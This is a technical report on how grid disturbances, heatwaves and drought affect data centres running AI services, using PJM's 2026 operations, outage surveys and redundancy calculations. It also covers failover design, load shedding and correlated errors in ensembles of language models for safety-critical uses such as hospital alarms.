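The two sides disagree less than they seem to. PJM needs the demand to come back promptly after the dip, but it does not need the servers to run on grid power during it. Schneider Electric, a UPS manufacturer, told the NERC conference that its older units wait for a second of stable voltage and then return the load gradually, over ten seconds by default. With updated software, they can restore 90% of the load within 0.3 seconds after a short dip. The servers have battery power in both cases, so the faster return need not make them less safe. The software update does not help chillers and pumps that have no UPS.

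PJM had a similar dispute over wind and solar plants, whose electronics also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. It has been firmer with data centres. *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) reports that a PJM director called the transfers "unsustainable" in September 2026. By November, PJM and NERC had each sent proposals for data centres to the federal regulator.

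### What happened to the computing

When a data centre transfers its load from the grid to its own batteries and generators, the servers keep running if that equipment works, and users notice nothing while the grid recovers. Savalia describes this as the normal result. The transfer of 22 July may have been a success for anyone using an AI service in Northern Virginia.

PJM, Dominion and NERC reported no lost computing services in their accounts of the Virginia transfers. This is only weak evidence that no services were lost, because none of the three monitors customers' servers. A grid operator's meter would show much the same thing whether a data centre's servers crashed or the data centre moved smoothly to its generators, so only the data centre's own records could show which happened.

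Some trouble is likely when so many sites switch together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one transfer in 500 goes wrong. With 60 sites, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (499/500)^60 ≈ 11%.

This assumes that the sites fail independently. If they share a design flaw, such as the generator controls that misread the supply at Google's London site, several could fail together.

A voltage dip can also cause a mass transfer that puts several availability zones in the same region on backup power at once. The zones will probably all keep running, but a service with copies in two of them depends on both zones' generators for the minutes they are on backup.

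### What heat did to PJM's grid in summer 2026

During the heatwave of 29 June to 5 July, average maximum temperatures across PJM's area, weighted by electricity demand, reached a record 36°C. Measured demand peaked at 162,713 megawatts on 2 July (Dajewski, 2026, *June Hot Weather Operations*). PJM estimates that it would have reached 168,158 megawatts if customers had not cut their use at its request. That would have broken the record of 165,563 megawatts set in 2006 (Micek, 2026). In May, PJM had forecast a summer peak of about 156,000 megawatts, but it had also published an "unlikely but plausible" case of around 169,000 (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026, *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid*).

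Supply was also short at the 2 July peak, when power plants with a combined capacity of 18,363 megawatts were out of action. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) gives the seasonal norm as 12,800 megawatts, about 5,600 lower. That difference is close to the 6,113 megawatts of demand that PJM expected to save that day through curtailment, in which customers draw less electricity. If outages had been at their normal level, PJM might have needed little or no curtailment.

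The shortage lasted well into the evening because solar output fell before demand did. When demand peaked, plants other than wind and solar had to supply 148,990 megawatts, and later that day they had to supply 153,498 megawatts.

The hours in the table come from *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) and the July operations log (PJM, 2026).

| PJM's action | 2 July | 3 July |
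|---|---|---|
| Curtailment by customers paid to be on call | 13:30–21:30 | 12:00–21:00 |
| Emergency curtailment, including customers whose generators may run only in an emergency | 17:30–21:00 | 14:30–20:45 |
| Emergency orders to power plants around Baltimore, Washington and in Virginia | 17:36–20:30 | 17:03–19:50 |
| Warning that large customers might have to switch to their own generators | 17:32–20:20 | 17:22–19:50 |

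These steps took PJM to the second of NERC's three emergency levels. At the third, involuntary power cuts are imminent or under way. PJM also reduced exports to its neighbours, some of which were also short of power. New York's grid operator issued an energy watch because heat had cut its reserves, according to E&E News' *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*.

PJM never ordered data centres to switch to their generators, although a federal order allowed it to. ReliabilityFirst, which monitors grid reliability in much of PJM's area, confirms that PJM gave no such order after the warning of 2 July. PJM served the record demand without resorting to blackouts. The heatwave is therefore evidence that the safety margin is shrinking, but not that heat cut off electricity to AI or other computing.

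Two milder heatwaves also required emergency measures. In the first, on 18–20 May, PJM (2026) called for about 820 megawatts of local curtailment, mostly around Baltimore and Washington and in Virginia, although the weighted average maximum temperature was only 32°C. Many power plants close for maintenance in spring, and PJM asked owners to bring theirs back. A grid can therefore run short in moderate heat early in the year. In the second, from 14 to 17 July, demand peaked at 159,021 megawatts and PJM stayed at the first emergency level. Thick wildfire smoke helped by keeping temperatures 1 to 4°C below the forecast, but it also made solar output harder to predict.

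### How heat and drought reduce supply

Gas turbines lose power in hot weather because warm air is thinner, so less of it passes through them. Output typically falls by half to one per cent for each degree. FactSet's *Heat Wave Drives Near Record Load in PJM* (2026) reports that gas plants supplied more than 70 gigawatts at the 2 July evening peak, so each one per cent lost would reduce PJM's supply by about 700 megawatts. Dajewski lists equipment faults and emissions limits as well as outdoor air among the causes of lost capacity, so heat does not explain all of the missing supply.

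Power lines also carry less in hot weather. Current heats a wire, making it stretch and sag, and on a hot day the wire reaches its safe limit at a lower current. PJM's log appears to show this effect on the line between Morrisville and Loudoun, which helps supply the Virginia data centres. The line's limit fell 6%, from 3,005 megavolt-amperes on the morning of 3 July to 2,817 that afternoon. PJM did not give a reason, but the limit had also dropped between morning and midday on 2 July.

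Such reductions matter most where the grid has little spare capacity. During the first July heatwave, PJM issued 68 local warnings that the failure of one more line or transformer could overload another. According to the log, no extra generation or switching was available for many of those in Virginia, so the remaining remedy was to cut off customers. Data centres there could have lost power even while PJM as a whole had enough electricity.

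Drought reduces supply more slowly. Hydroelectric plants need water behind the dam, and many coal, gas and nuclear plants need river water for cooling. In August 2021, low water at Lake Oroville in California shut down the Edward Hyatt hydroelectric plant for the first time since it opened in the 1960s. In summer 2022, the French power company EDF cut output at several nuclear plants because the rivers that cooled them were too warm. PJM did not mention drought in its reviews of the July heatwaves, so its difficulties that month are evidence about heat alone.

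### Short faults and long shortages

A line fault and a heatwave shortage test different parts of a data centre. A fault comes without warning and lasts a fraction of a second, so the outcome depends on the UPS, the cooling controls and whether the generators start. In a shortage, the voltage may remain usable and operators have time to prepare. PJM issued its first hot-weather alert on 25 June, a week before the peak. Large customers would have had 15 minutes' notice to switch to their generators, enough time to start them and check the cooling before disconnecting from the grid.

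Fuel is the main constraint in a long shortage. The two warnings about large customers' generators covered just over five hours in total, well within the 12 hours of fuel that the Uptime Institute requires. But curtailment for customers paid to be on call lasted 17 hours over the two days. A data centre that ran on diesel throughout would have needed a delivery overnight, when many of its neighbours might have been ordering fuel too.

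A fault during a shortage would be harder to handle than either alone. If data centres disconnected suddenly, the drop in demand would ease the shortage, but voltage could jump because operators connect extra capacitors to support it on such days. Reconnecting the data centres could then be more dangerous. NERC warns that large loads reconnecting without control are difficult to balance, and on the evening of 2 July PJM had little spare generation to meet a sudden 3,800-megawatt rise in demand.

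## How large the risk is, from outage statistics and climate models

Incident reports and grid records show how data centres fail, but not how often. Two attempts to count outages seem to disagree. The Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, reports that outages per site fell for the fifth year running. In October, Data Center Dynamics ran the headline *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, citing the Energy Incident Register, a public list of accidents involving energy and grid equipment.

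Both counts cover data centres in general. Donnellan and colleagues say they do not yet focus on dedicated AI sites, because most opened only recently and their designs vary widely.

### Who counts what

In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, 50% of 754 operators said their organisation had had an impactful outage in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. That fall is far too large to be chance. The latest drop, from 53% to 50%, could be due to chance, because sampling error alone can produce a five-point gap between samples of this size. Successive surveys also overlap by two years, so a recent change takes time to appear in the results.

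Donnellan and colleagues describe the trend as a fall per site, but the question was about the whole organisation, so a company with ten outages counts the same as a company with one.

The register's compilers work from published reports. According to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026), they listed eight data centre incidents worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 by mid-October. Of the 93 incidents since 2010, 52 were fires or other overheating accidents. The compilers then added more cases, nearly all of them old, which raised the total to 174.

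| Version of the register | Incidents 2010–2023 | Incidents since January 2024 | Yearly average before 2024 | Yearly average since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First count, 93 incidents | 46 | 47 | 3.3 | 17 |
| Revised count, 174 incidents | 124 | 50 | 8.9 | 18 |

In the first count, incidents were five times as frequent since 2024 as before. In the revised count they were twice as frequent, only because the compilers had found more old cases, which are harder to find than recent ones. The compilers publish entries based on the first press reports and recheck them as more sources appear, as they did with Energy Incident Register's *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut* (2026).

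The rise from eight incidents in 2024 to 20 in 2025 is more reliable, because the revision added only three cases from 2024 onwards. If the true rate had not changed, a gap that large would occur less than 4% of the time. Industry growth explains some of the rise. The largest data centre companies have committed at least $750 billion in 2026, compared with $450 billion in 2025, according to Moody's figures in Fortune (2026). But growth cannot explain the whole rise, because there were not two and a half times as many data centres in 2025 as in 2024. Closer press attention probably also contributed.

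A count of grid battery failures can mislead if it isn't compared with installed capacity. Science Feedback quotes the research institute EPRI as saying that failures per year stayed roughly constant while installed capacity grew from 11 gigawatt-hours in 2018 to over 300 in 2024. Failures per gigawatt-hour therefore fell by more than 95%.

In both records, major data centre fires have gradually become more frequent. Donnellan and colleagues attribute this partly to lithium-ion batteries in UPS systems and suggest that rapid construction may explain some of the increase. Fires are a small share of all outages, so they can increase while the overall outage rate falls.

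The register also misses most outages. About 377 operators in the 2025 survey reported at least one outage in three years, and about 38 of them rated their worst outage as serious or severe. The register lists 50 incidents worldwide in almost three years. The survey is the better guide for a hospital choosing a provider, which needs to know how often a typical site fails, even though the Uptime Institute sells certification and advice to the companies it surveys.

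Donnellan and colleagues acknowledge that the institute's own collection of press reports has the same weakness as the register. The collection has included between 109 and 122 outages a year since 2020, but its compilers no longer include the smallest ones. Its severity figures are also inconsistent, because serious and severe outages are given as 15 to 20 in most years in the text, while the percentages for 2025 imply about 41.

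### The yearly odds for one operator

If outages strike at random, a 50% chance over three years corresponds to a yearly chance of

1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 21%,

down from about 36% in 2020. Only a tenth of the operators with an outage called their worst one serious or severe. That is 5% of all operators over three years, or roughly 1.7% a year.

These ratings mostly reflect money, reputation and legal compliance, and safety is a criterion only at the top two of the five levels. A ten-minute outage that silenced a patient alarm could be rated "minimal" if few customers noticed.

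Power is the main cause when a data centre itself fails. Of the 96 operators who named the primary cause of their most recent impactful outage in the 2025 survey, 45% named power, down from 54% a year earlier. No other cause exceeded 14%. With so few answers, the 45% could be off by ten points either way, so the fall may not be real.

A broader survey in early 2026 asked 403 respondents for the most common cause of any interruption to their computing services, including faults that began outside the building. Of these, 23% named networks, 21% named power, nearly a fifth named software or other IT systems, and at most 10% named cooling. Among respondents who had had an outage, power and cooling together made up a little over a third of the answers. An AI service is therefore more likely to go down because of a network or software fault than because its building lost power or cooling.

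The power failures mostly happened in the equipment meant to protect against them. Of 129 respondents with power-related outages, 39% named the UPS as a cause, 34% the switches that transfer the load to another supply, and 28% the generators (each respondent could pick up to three causes). Failures of this kind also stopped Google's sites in Ohio, the Netherlands and London.

Power and cooling together account for at most 59% of the impactful outages in the 2025 survey. If the same proportion applies to serious and severe outages, a rough upper estimate of an operator's chance of such an outage from either cause is 1% a year, or nearly 10% over ten years. That risk is uncomfortably high for a patient alarm with no fallback, though acceptable for an office system.

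The surveys do not show how much of that 1% comes from heat or grid stress, because their list of causes has no entry for weather. An operator whose chiller failed on a 40°C day would presumably choose "cooling". Donnellan and colleagues also do not expect grid failure to be a primary cause, because they assume a resilient site has its own power supply. By that reasoning, Google's London outage of October 2026 would count as a failure of the generators or their controls, although it began with a broken grid cable. This classification is reasonable for deciding what to repair, but it hides how often grid problems forced sites to rely on their backup equipment.

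In the same surveys, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed to their serious outages, and 87% of operators with an impactful outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Heat could also have contributed to these outages, since an operator can neglect a cooling plant for years before a hot day exposes the problem. Only 55% of respondents include climate risk in their risk assessments, while 80% include the building's electrical systems.

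AI sites may do worse than these averages. Donnellan and colleagues report that developers built some large training sites quickly, with designs like those of cryptocurrency mines, though newer ones tend to have better protection. Equipment shortages have also led some owners to buy second-hand or unproven parts, which the institute believes contributed to several failures.

### What First Street's 54% measures

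Climate studies start instead with the weather. In June 2026 First Street, a company that sells climate-risk data, published the most widely quoted figure. Its *Climate Risk in Global Data Center Markets* puts 54% of the world's data centre capacity above "defined thresholds for heat or drought". The analysis covers 97 markets, according to the company's *79% of Global Data Center Capacity Faces Elevated Climate Risk* (2026).

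*Heat waves and drought imperil data center operations, report says* (Frank, 2026) describes this share of capacity as 54% of all data centres. The share of buildings above the thresholds could be much higher or lower, because one gigawatt campus holds as much capacity as a hundred 10-megawatt buildings.

Analysts produce a figure like this by taking hazard data, such as the number of very hot days a place has each year, setting a danger threshold, and adding up the data centre capacity in places that exceed it. The exposed share depends largely on the threshold. Lowering it from 30 very hot days a year to 20 would raise the share without any change in the weather or the buildings. Combining heat and drought also puts a hot site with plenty of water in the same group as a cool site with little.

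For floods, wind and wildfire, First Street finds that 79% of capacity is in *markets* with elevated risk. A data centre on a hill and another beside a river in the same city would both count. Using market-level figures is less of a problem for heat, which usually varies less within a city than flood risk does.

Exposure is also a poor measure of the chance of failure, which depends most on the gap between the local extreme temperature and the temperature the cooling plant can handle. A hazard map shows only the local extreme. According to TechRadar's *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (2026), 89% of data-centre capacity in the Asia-Pacific region is in areas of chronic heat or drought, compared with about 50% in Europe and 46% in North America. This doesn't imply that data centres in Asia overheat nearly twice as often as those in Europe, because an engineer in Singapore expects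 heat and humidity all year and chooses equipment to match. London has a mild climate, yet the cooling at Guy's Hospital failed on a day far hotter than it was designed for.

First Street links chronic heat and water shortage mainly to cost. GlobeSt (2026), a property news site, explains that chronic stress raises energy and water bills and lowers efficiency over time, while floods, wind and wildfire cause sudden downtime. The 54% figure is therefore a better indicator of running costs than of how often an AI service will stop.

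### Google's estimate of its cooling shortfall

Google's forecasting framework, Prometheus, estimates how much cooling a data centre will need over its lifetime as temperatures rise. Miller (2026), in *Are Data Centers Ready for the Future of Heat?*, reports that Google has applied it to 30 working sites of its own. To keep reliability at today's level, the sites would need 11% more cooling capacity on average, and the least prepared would need 48% more.

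A shortfall of 11% would use up much of a site's spare cooling capacity, though it would not necessarily shut the site down. Suppose an N+1 building has four chillers and a spare. If the hottest days require 11% more cooling, the building needs the equivalent of 4.4 chillers. All five together can supply that, so nobody notices a problem, but if one fails, the remaining four provide only 90% of what the servers need. At the site with a 48% shortfall, the load would need 5.9 chillers, and the hall would overheat even with all five working.

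This is why a warmer climate can raise the risk of an outage long before heat alone causes one.

Miller writes that about 12% of locations exceed their design temperatures often enough to warrant upgrades soon, which would be three or four of the 30. A further 30% have too little work that can wait, so their operators could not reduce the heat by pausing jobs the way Google did in London in 2022. Sites that mostly answer live AI requests would have the same problem.

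The 11% is a forecast that depends on how fast the climate warms, how long each building stays in use and how much heat its future servers produce. It is also based on keeping reliability at its present level, which may be too low for a medical service. Google's sites are probably newer and better monitored than most, so the average could be a poor guide to an old server room in a hospital. Even so, Prometheus is more informative about outage risk than First Street's percentage, because Google knows what each plant can handle.

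Humidity adds to the problem. The University of Kansas's *Rising heat, humidity threatens cheaper AI data center cooling methods* describes research led by University of Hawaiʻi atmospheric scientist Christina Karamperidou. Her team compared past and projected temperature and humidity worldwide and found that future conditions may limit the use of one of the cheapest and most energy-efficient ways to cool a data centre, which would leave operators more dependent on chillers.

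### Drought, and the trade between water and electricity

There is much less evidence for drought as a cause of outages than for heat. No confirmed case of a drought or water restriction shutting down a data centre appears in the accounts from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, in the hospital reviews or in the Uptime Institute's list of ten major outages in 2025. The one cooling failure on that list followed a mistake during maintenance. Frank predicts that water restrictions "could force shutdowns".

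A water shortage may still have caused an outage without the public knowing the cause. An operator might report a loss of water simply as a cooling failure, and a company in a dispute with its neighbours over water would be reluctant to publicise a shortage. But drought develops over weeks or months, which gives operators time to bring in water, move work elsewhere or change how they cool the building, so its usual effect is probably a higher bill.

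Many data centres are exposed to water stress because they evaporate water to save electricity. S&P Global, which has matched the locations of 9,055 data centres with present and projected water stress, names evaporative cooling as the main way existing sites consume water.

Engineers measure a data center's electricity overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power its servers draw. A PUE of 1.5 means every megawatt of computing needs another half megawatt, mostly for cooling. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that evaporative assistance lowers the highest hourly PUE by roughly 10 to 30% compared with purely dry cooling.

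Take a site that may draw 100 megawatts from the grid and whose PUE reaches 1.5 on the hottest afternoon with dry cooling.

| Cooling on the hottest afternoon | PUE | Power left for servers |
|---|---|---|
| Dry only | 1.5 | 67 MW |
| Evaporative help, 10% lower PUE | 1.35 | 74 MW |
| Evaporative help, 30% lower PUE | 1.05 | 95 MW |

The last row is an extreme case. PUE cannot fall below 1, so a 30% reduction is possible only where dry cooling performs very badly.

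*Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* treats water as a kind of power capacity and proposes using it to run more servers. For data centres built after 2023, this could free more than 10 to 30 gigawatts for computing by 2030, compared with dry cooling everywhere. But the extra servers would depend on the water. If the supply stopped on the hottest afternoon, the operator in the example would have to switch off between 10 and 30% of the servers, or the whole hall if the cooling equipment could not run dry.

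The same proposal includes water tanks, because droughts may interrupt supply even in places that have historically had plenty of water. Based on Zhang and colleagues' estimates of water use, cooling 74 megawatts of servers for ten hot hours would take between 0.3 and 1.9 million litres. The upper figure is most of an Olympic swimming pool, so a tank can supply enough water for an afternoon or during a burst main, but not for a whole dry summer.

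The extra electricity that dry cooling needs is mostly drawn on hot afternoons, when the grid has least to spare.

### A simulated emergency on a small grid

*Evaluating Grid Resilience in the Era of Ever-Increasing Data Centers* (Du, Ardiles-Cruz and Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a data centre's demand peaking during a grid emergency. It uses the IEEE 30-bus system, a standard test grid with 30 buses, the points where lines, power stations and customers connect.

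The model covers nine hours in 15-minute steps. At each step it finds the cheapest way to run the power stations and batteries, with a heavy penalty for any demand left unmet. Power has to balance at every bus:

generation + battery discharge − battery charging + unserved demand − demand = net flow out along the lines.

The total of the unserved demand, multiplied by the length of each step, gives the unserved energy in megawatt-hours.

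The researchers replaced the ordinary customers at one bus with a data centre that used the same total energy at a constant 26.3 megawatts, then raised its demand to 1.5 and 2 times that level. The emergency lasted 45 minutes during the peak. In one version, the power stations at two buses lost 90% of their capacity. In another, six lines could carry only 5% of their normal limit. In the third, both happened together.

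| Demand at the bus | Unserved energy, power stations reduced | Lines reduced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 0.9 MWh | 6.1 MWh | 6.2 MWh |
| Data centre with the same energy use | 0 | 3.1 MWh | 3.2 MWh |
| Data centre, 1.5 times as large | 4.1 MWh | 12.9 MWh | 13.0 MWh |
| Data centre, twice as large | 9.1 MWh | 22.8 MWh | 22.9 MWh |

The data centre with constant demand caused less trouble than the customers it replaced, because their demand peaked around the time of the emergency. The harm came from the data centre's size and from the failed lines, with the missing power stations contributing much less than the lines.

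In a further test, the largest data centre demanded 20% more power during the emergency and slightly less at other times, so its total demand stayed the same. Unserved energy rose by 34.4%, from 22.9 to 30.8 megawatt-hours. The extra demand was 20% of 52.6 megawatts, or 10.5 megawatts. Over 45 minutes, that is 7.9 megawatt-hours, which accounts for the entire increase. The lines to the data centre were already full, so they could not deliver any of the extra power.

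Du and colleagues say that their values apply only to this grid, this location and these faults, so the 34.4% is not a general estimate of how coinciding demand affects a grid. They chose the bus as a stress test because it was close to the failing equipment. If the lines had had spare capacity, the same 20% might have added nothing. They also assumed the sizes of the faults rather than taking them from records of a heatwave. A real network such as PJM's has thousands of buses and many more routes for power, but the local line limits in Virginia in July 2026 show that it can have similar bottlenecks.

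The model also leaves out voltage and anything that happens within seconds, so it cannot reproduce the sudden load transfers seen in Virginia. The simulated data centre has no generators of its own. It received 94% of the energy it needed over the nine hours, but was short of about 59% during the 45-minute emergency. A real data centre would have to cover that gap from its UPS and generators or switch off more than half of its load.

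## Reliability calculations and the design of failover and fallback

A service that cannot tolerate the loss of its data centre needs a second one. Engineers calculate the benefit of a second site the same way for AI as for any other computing. The AI-specific evidence comes mostly from commercial language models rather than medical or military services.

### What a second site is worth

Suppose a service runs at two sites, either of which can do all the work, and each site is down 0.1% of the time, or 8.8 hours a year. The service stops only when both are down. If the failures are independent, the chance of this at any moment is the two chances multiplied together, as AWS's *Availability with redundancy* explains:

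0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so both sites would be down together for about 32 seconds a year.

That figure collapses if the sites have something in common. Brooker (2023) gives a formula for copies that share a building. If the building works for a fraction D of the time, and each of N servers in it works for a fraction A, the service works for

D × (1 − (1 − A)^N).

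Adding servers brings the term in brackets closer to 1, but the result can never exceed D. For example, if a building is down 8.8 hours a year, ten servers in it will be down for at least that long.

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for half a century. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guidance on modelling it to an American reactor study of 1975. One of the simplest methods, which a handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists among its models, is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each site's failures has a cause that stops both sites, while the rest are independent. If each site is down for a fraction q of the time, both are down for

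βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With β at 5% and q at 0.1%, downtime is 0.00005 + 0.0000009 of the year, or about 27 minutes. Independent failures contribute only 28 seconds of that.

| Share of failures common to both sites (β) | Time both are down in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes |
| 5% | 27 minutes |
| 20% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 23 minutes |

A third site exposed to the same shared causes would remove most of the 28 seconds of downtime from independent failures, but none of the 26 minutes from shared causes. Halving β would save 13 minutes, so an operator with money for one improvement should usually make the two existing sites less alike rather than add a third.

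The 27 minutes is also an average over many years. If each site fails once a year for 8.8 hours and one failure in 20 is shared, the service will run for about 20 years between joint failures and then stop for nearly nine hours. The designers of a patient alarm have to plan for an outage of that length.

### How heat and a shared grid raise the common share

Hot weather makes two sites more likely to be down at the same time, even when each fails for its own reasons. Suppose half of each site's 8.8 hours of annual downtime falls on the ten hottest days of the year, and both sites have the same weather. On those days each is down 1.8% of the time, so both are down together for about five minutes a year. That is nine times as long as for two sites whose outages are independent.

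If the coolers at the two sites also have the same design limit, they may fail in the same hours. All the hot-weather downtime could then be shared, which would put β at 50% and joint downtime above four hours. The two data centres at Guy's and St Thomas' came close to this in July 2022.

When two sites share a grid, an outage puts both on backup power at the same time. Suppose each site's generators fail to start once in 100 attempts. If these failures are independent, both sites' generators would fail in one grid outage out of 10,000. But if both sites use the same faulty control logic, both could fail in one out of 100.

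Operators can't easily measure β from their own records, because joint failures are rare. In the example with one joint failure every 20 years, a decade of records has a 60% chance of containing none, so a decade without one is poor evidence that two sites are independent. Operators can learn more by listing what the sites share, such as a substation, a fuel supplier, a design temperature or a software version.

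AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes one way to shorten that list. Engineers update its virtual-machine service in different zones on different days, so a bad update should affect only one zone. AI companies could release new model versions the same way. Staggered releases don't protect against the weather, so protection from a heatwave or a grid collapse generally requires another region.

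### Room for the lost zone's work

Surviving zones also need enough spare capacity. If n equal zones each run at a fraction u of capacity and one fails, each survivor has to carry

u × n / (n − 1).

If one of three equally loaded zones fails and the other two split its load evenly, each survivor's utilization rises from u to 3u/2. This must not exceed 1, so u can be at most two-thirds. If each zone were running at 80% before the failure, each survivor would face 0.8 × 3/2, or 120% of its capacity.

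AWS follows this rule for its own services, running each of three zones at 66% of its tested load. AWS's *Zonal services* shows how much extra capacity this requires. A customer who needs six servers has to run nine, three in each zone, which is 50% more. With two zones the extra is 100%, and with four it is 33%. To survive the loss of any two zones out of three, the customer would need 18 servers, or 200% more.

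When a cluster fails, the clusters that take over its traffic may become so overloaded that they answer fewer requests than before. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, describes a cluster that normally answers 1,000 requests a second. When a neighbouring cluster fails and demand rises to 1,200, servers run out of memory or processor time, and the number of successful answers falls well below 1,000. When servers crash, their work moves to the rest, which may then crash too. If only a tenth of the servers are still healthy, demand may have to fall to about a tenth of normal before the cluster can recover.

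Customers' software can make an outage worse by resending failed requests. According to Google's *Handling Overload*, allowing three attempts per request can nearly triple the traffic, while limiting retries to 10% of a customer's requests keeps it to about 1.1 times the original level. A hospital system that keeps resending its scans could therefore help prolong the outage.

Giving safety-critical requests priority can keep them running when a zone fails. For example, three zones with a capacity of 100 units each, running at 80%, serve a demand of 240 units. If one zone fails, the other two can handle 200. If 60 units of the demand are safety-critical, the remaining zones can serve all of them first, and the 40-unit shortfall falls on other requests.

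| Rule during the shortage | Safety-critical requests answered | Other requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the excess at random | 83% | 83% |
| Serve safety-critical requests first | 100% | 78% |

The other customers lose only five percentage points more than they would have anyway. Both results assume that the servers refuse excess requests using little computing capacity, instead of crashing. Priority also stops working if too many requests have it. In this example, the two zones can't serve all safety-critical requests once these exceed 83% of demand.

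Google sorts requests between its own systems into four levels and refuses lower levels first. It expects teams to keep enough capacity for everything in the top two. Requests from live services start in the second-highest level, so a patient alarm, for example, would need the highest level to gain any advantage. InfoQ's *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix* describes a similar arrangement, in which viewers' requests can take capacity from less important traffic. Both schemes are internal, so a hospital that buys an AI service should ask for priority or reserved capacity in its contract.

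### Copies that run together and copies that wait

In an active-active design, copies in every zone answer requests all the time. When one copy stops responding, the load balancer that distributes the requests sends them to the others, so nobody has to start anything. In an active-standby design, one copy does the work while another keeps its data up to date and waits to take over. This suits databases, where a single leader has to decide the order of changes.

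AWS prefers both designs to launching replacements after a failure, because a launch depends on complicated software that is more likely to malfunction during an outage. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* acknowledges that launching later is cheaper. That approach may suit a service that can wait hours.

A standby copy helps only if the switch to it works. If the main site fails once a year for 8.8 hours and the switch fails one time in 20, failed switches cause an average of 26 minutes of downtime a year. A β of 5%, meaning that 5% of failures disable both copies at once, would cause about the same downtime. An operator can reduce the downtime from failed switches by practicing the switch.

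Databases often keep three replicas and accept a change only when two agree. This prevents two replicas that have lost contact from each accepting different changes. With independent failures, the chance that at least two of the three are down is

3q²(1 − q) + q³,

which comes to about 95 seconds a year when q is 0.1%. Three replicas that need a majority are therefore down three times as long as two copies either of which can answer. The extra downtime buys consistent records, and only if the three replicas are in separate places, which Coinbase's were not. An AI model that just reads a scan and returns a score doesn't need a majority. The list of which patients staff have already seen probably does.

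Partial faults are harder to handle, because a server can return bad results while still passing the load balancer's health check. AWS calculates that a request passing through N services, each spread over three zones, has a (2/3)^N chance of avoiding a zone with such a fault. An imaging tool that calls an image store, then the model, then the work list would avoid the faulty zone 30% of the time, or 67% of the time if all three calls stayed in the zone where the request arrived.

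### Voting on an AI system's answers

Designers can also have several AI models vote on an answer. Three copies of one model usually make the same mistakes, so a vote among them can catch errors caused by a damaged processor but not those caused by a flaw in the model.

Using different models improves reliability less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A careful buyer would be likely to choose such models.

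*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. The paper applies it to repeated attempts by one model, where a correlation of 0.3 reduces eight votes to 2.6. Three votes would be worth 1.9.

Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models picked for their differences gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The gains were mostly small, such as 9.0 wrong answers per 100 instead of 9.9 on one general knowledge test. The largest was 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100, on a very hard exam where the groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. That could be a good tradeoff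 for a hospital, because a radiologist can review the cases on which the models disagree. But all these results come from written questions, and programs that read scans may overlap more or less in their errors.

### Why AI services are harder to move

A web server can move to almost any spare machine, but a large model may need several accelerators of a particular type (scarce, specialised processors that run AI) to be free at the same site.

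Loading the model also takes time. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured how long popular language models took to start. A model's size is counted in parameters, the numbers it learns in training.

| Model size | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Under 10 billion parameters | about 50 seconds |
| About 70 billion | about 160 seconds |
| Over 400 billion | about 300 seconds |

Their software cut the wait before the first output by a factor of up to 7.2. Even if the largest models got that full speedup, they would take about 40 seconds to produce their first output, not counting the time needed to find a free machine and get the model's files onto its disk. An imaging triage tool could easily tolerate a 40-second delay, but a patient alarm or a missile-warning aid needs a second copy of the model already loaded.

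Smaller faults can also stop a large model, because when it is split across several accelerators, the failure of one can halt all of them. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that kept serving at high speed after as many as three accelerators had failed. *xLLM Technical Report* (2025) warns that reloading the model during live use may take so long that all the urgent requests on the failed machine time out. Its design instead moves those requests to another machine and rebuilds their intermediate results there.

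A second site gives less protection against faults in the software that runs the model, because both sites normally use the same software. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's AI services over three months. About 60% began in the inference engine, the program that loads a model and runs requests through it, and about 20% in infrastructure, such as faulty machines or a shortage of capacity. Another Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), names infrastructure as the main cause. The results may differ partly because Ranganathan and colleagues count time-outs and exhausted resources as engine failures.

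About 96% of the 156 incidents affected only one endpoint, the address to which customers send requests for a model. A copy of the model behind a separate endpoint might therefore have kept working during many of them, though a defect that appears only under heavy load could occur in each copy as traffic shifts to it.

Operators who cannot get enough accelerators to run a second copy of their main model may fall back on a smaller one, which will behave differently. Suppose the main model on a ward detects 90 of every 100 patients who deteriorate and raises four alerts a day. A substitute with the same alert threshold might detect only 60, or might raise so many alerts, say 40 a day, that nurses start to ignore them. The hospital has to set a separate threshold for the substitute and test the model on the hospital's own patients. It also has to test the changeover, because a model that has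 just started may lack the previous hours of readings and miss a slow decline.

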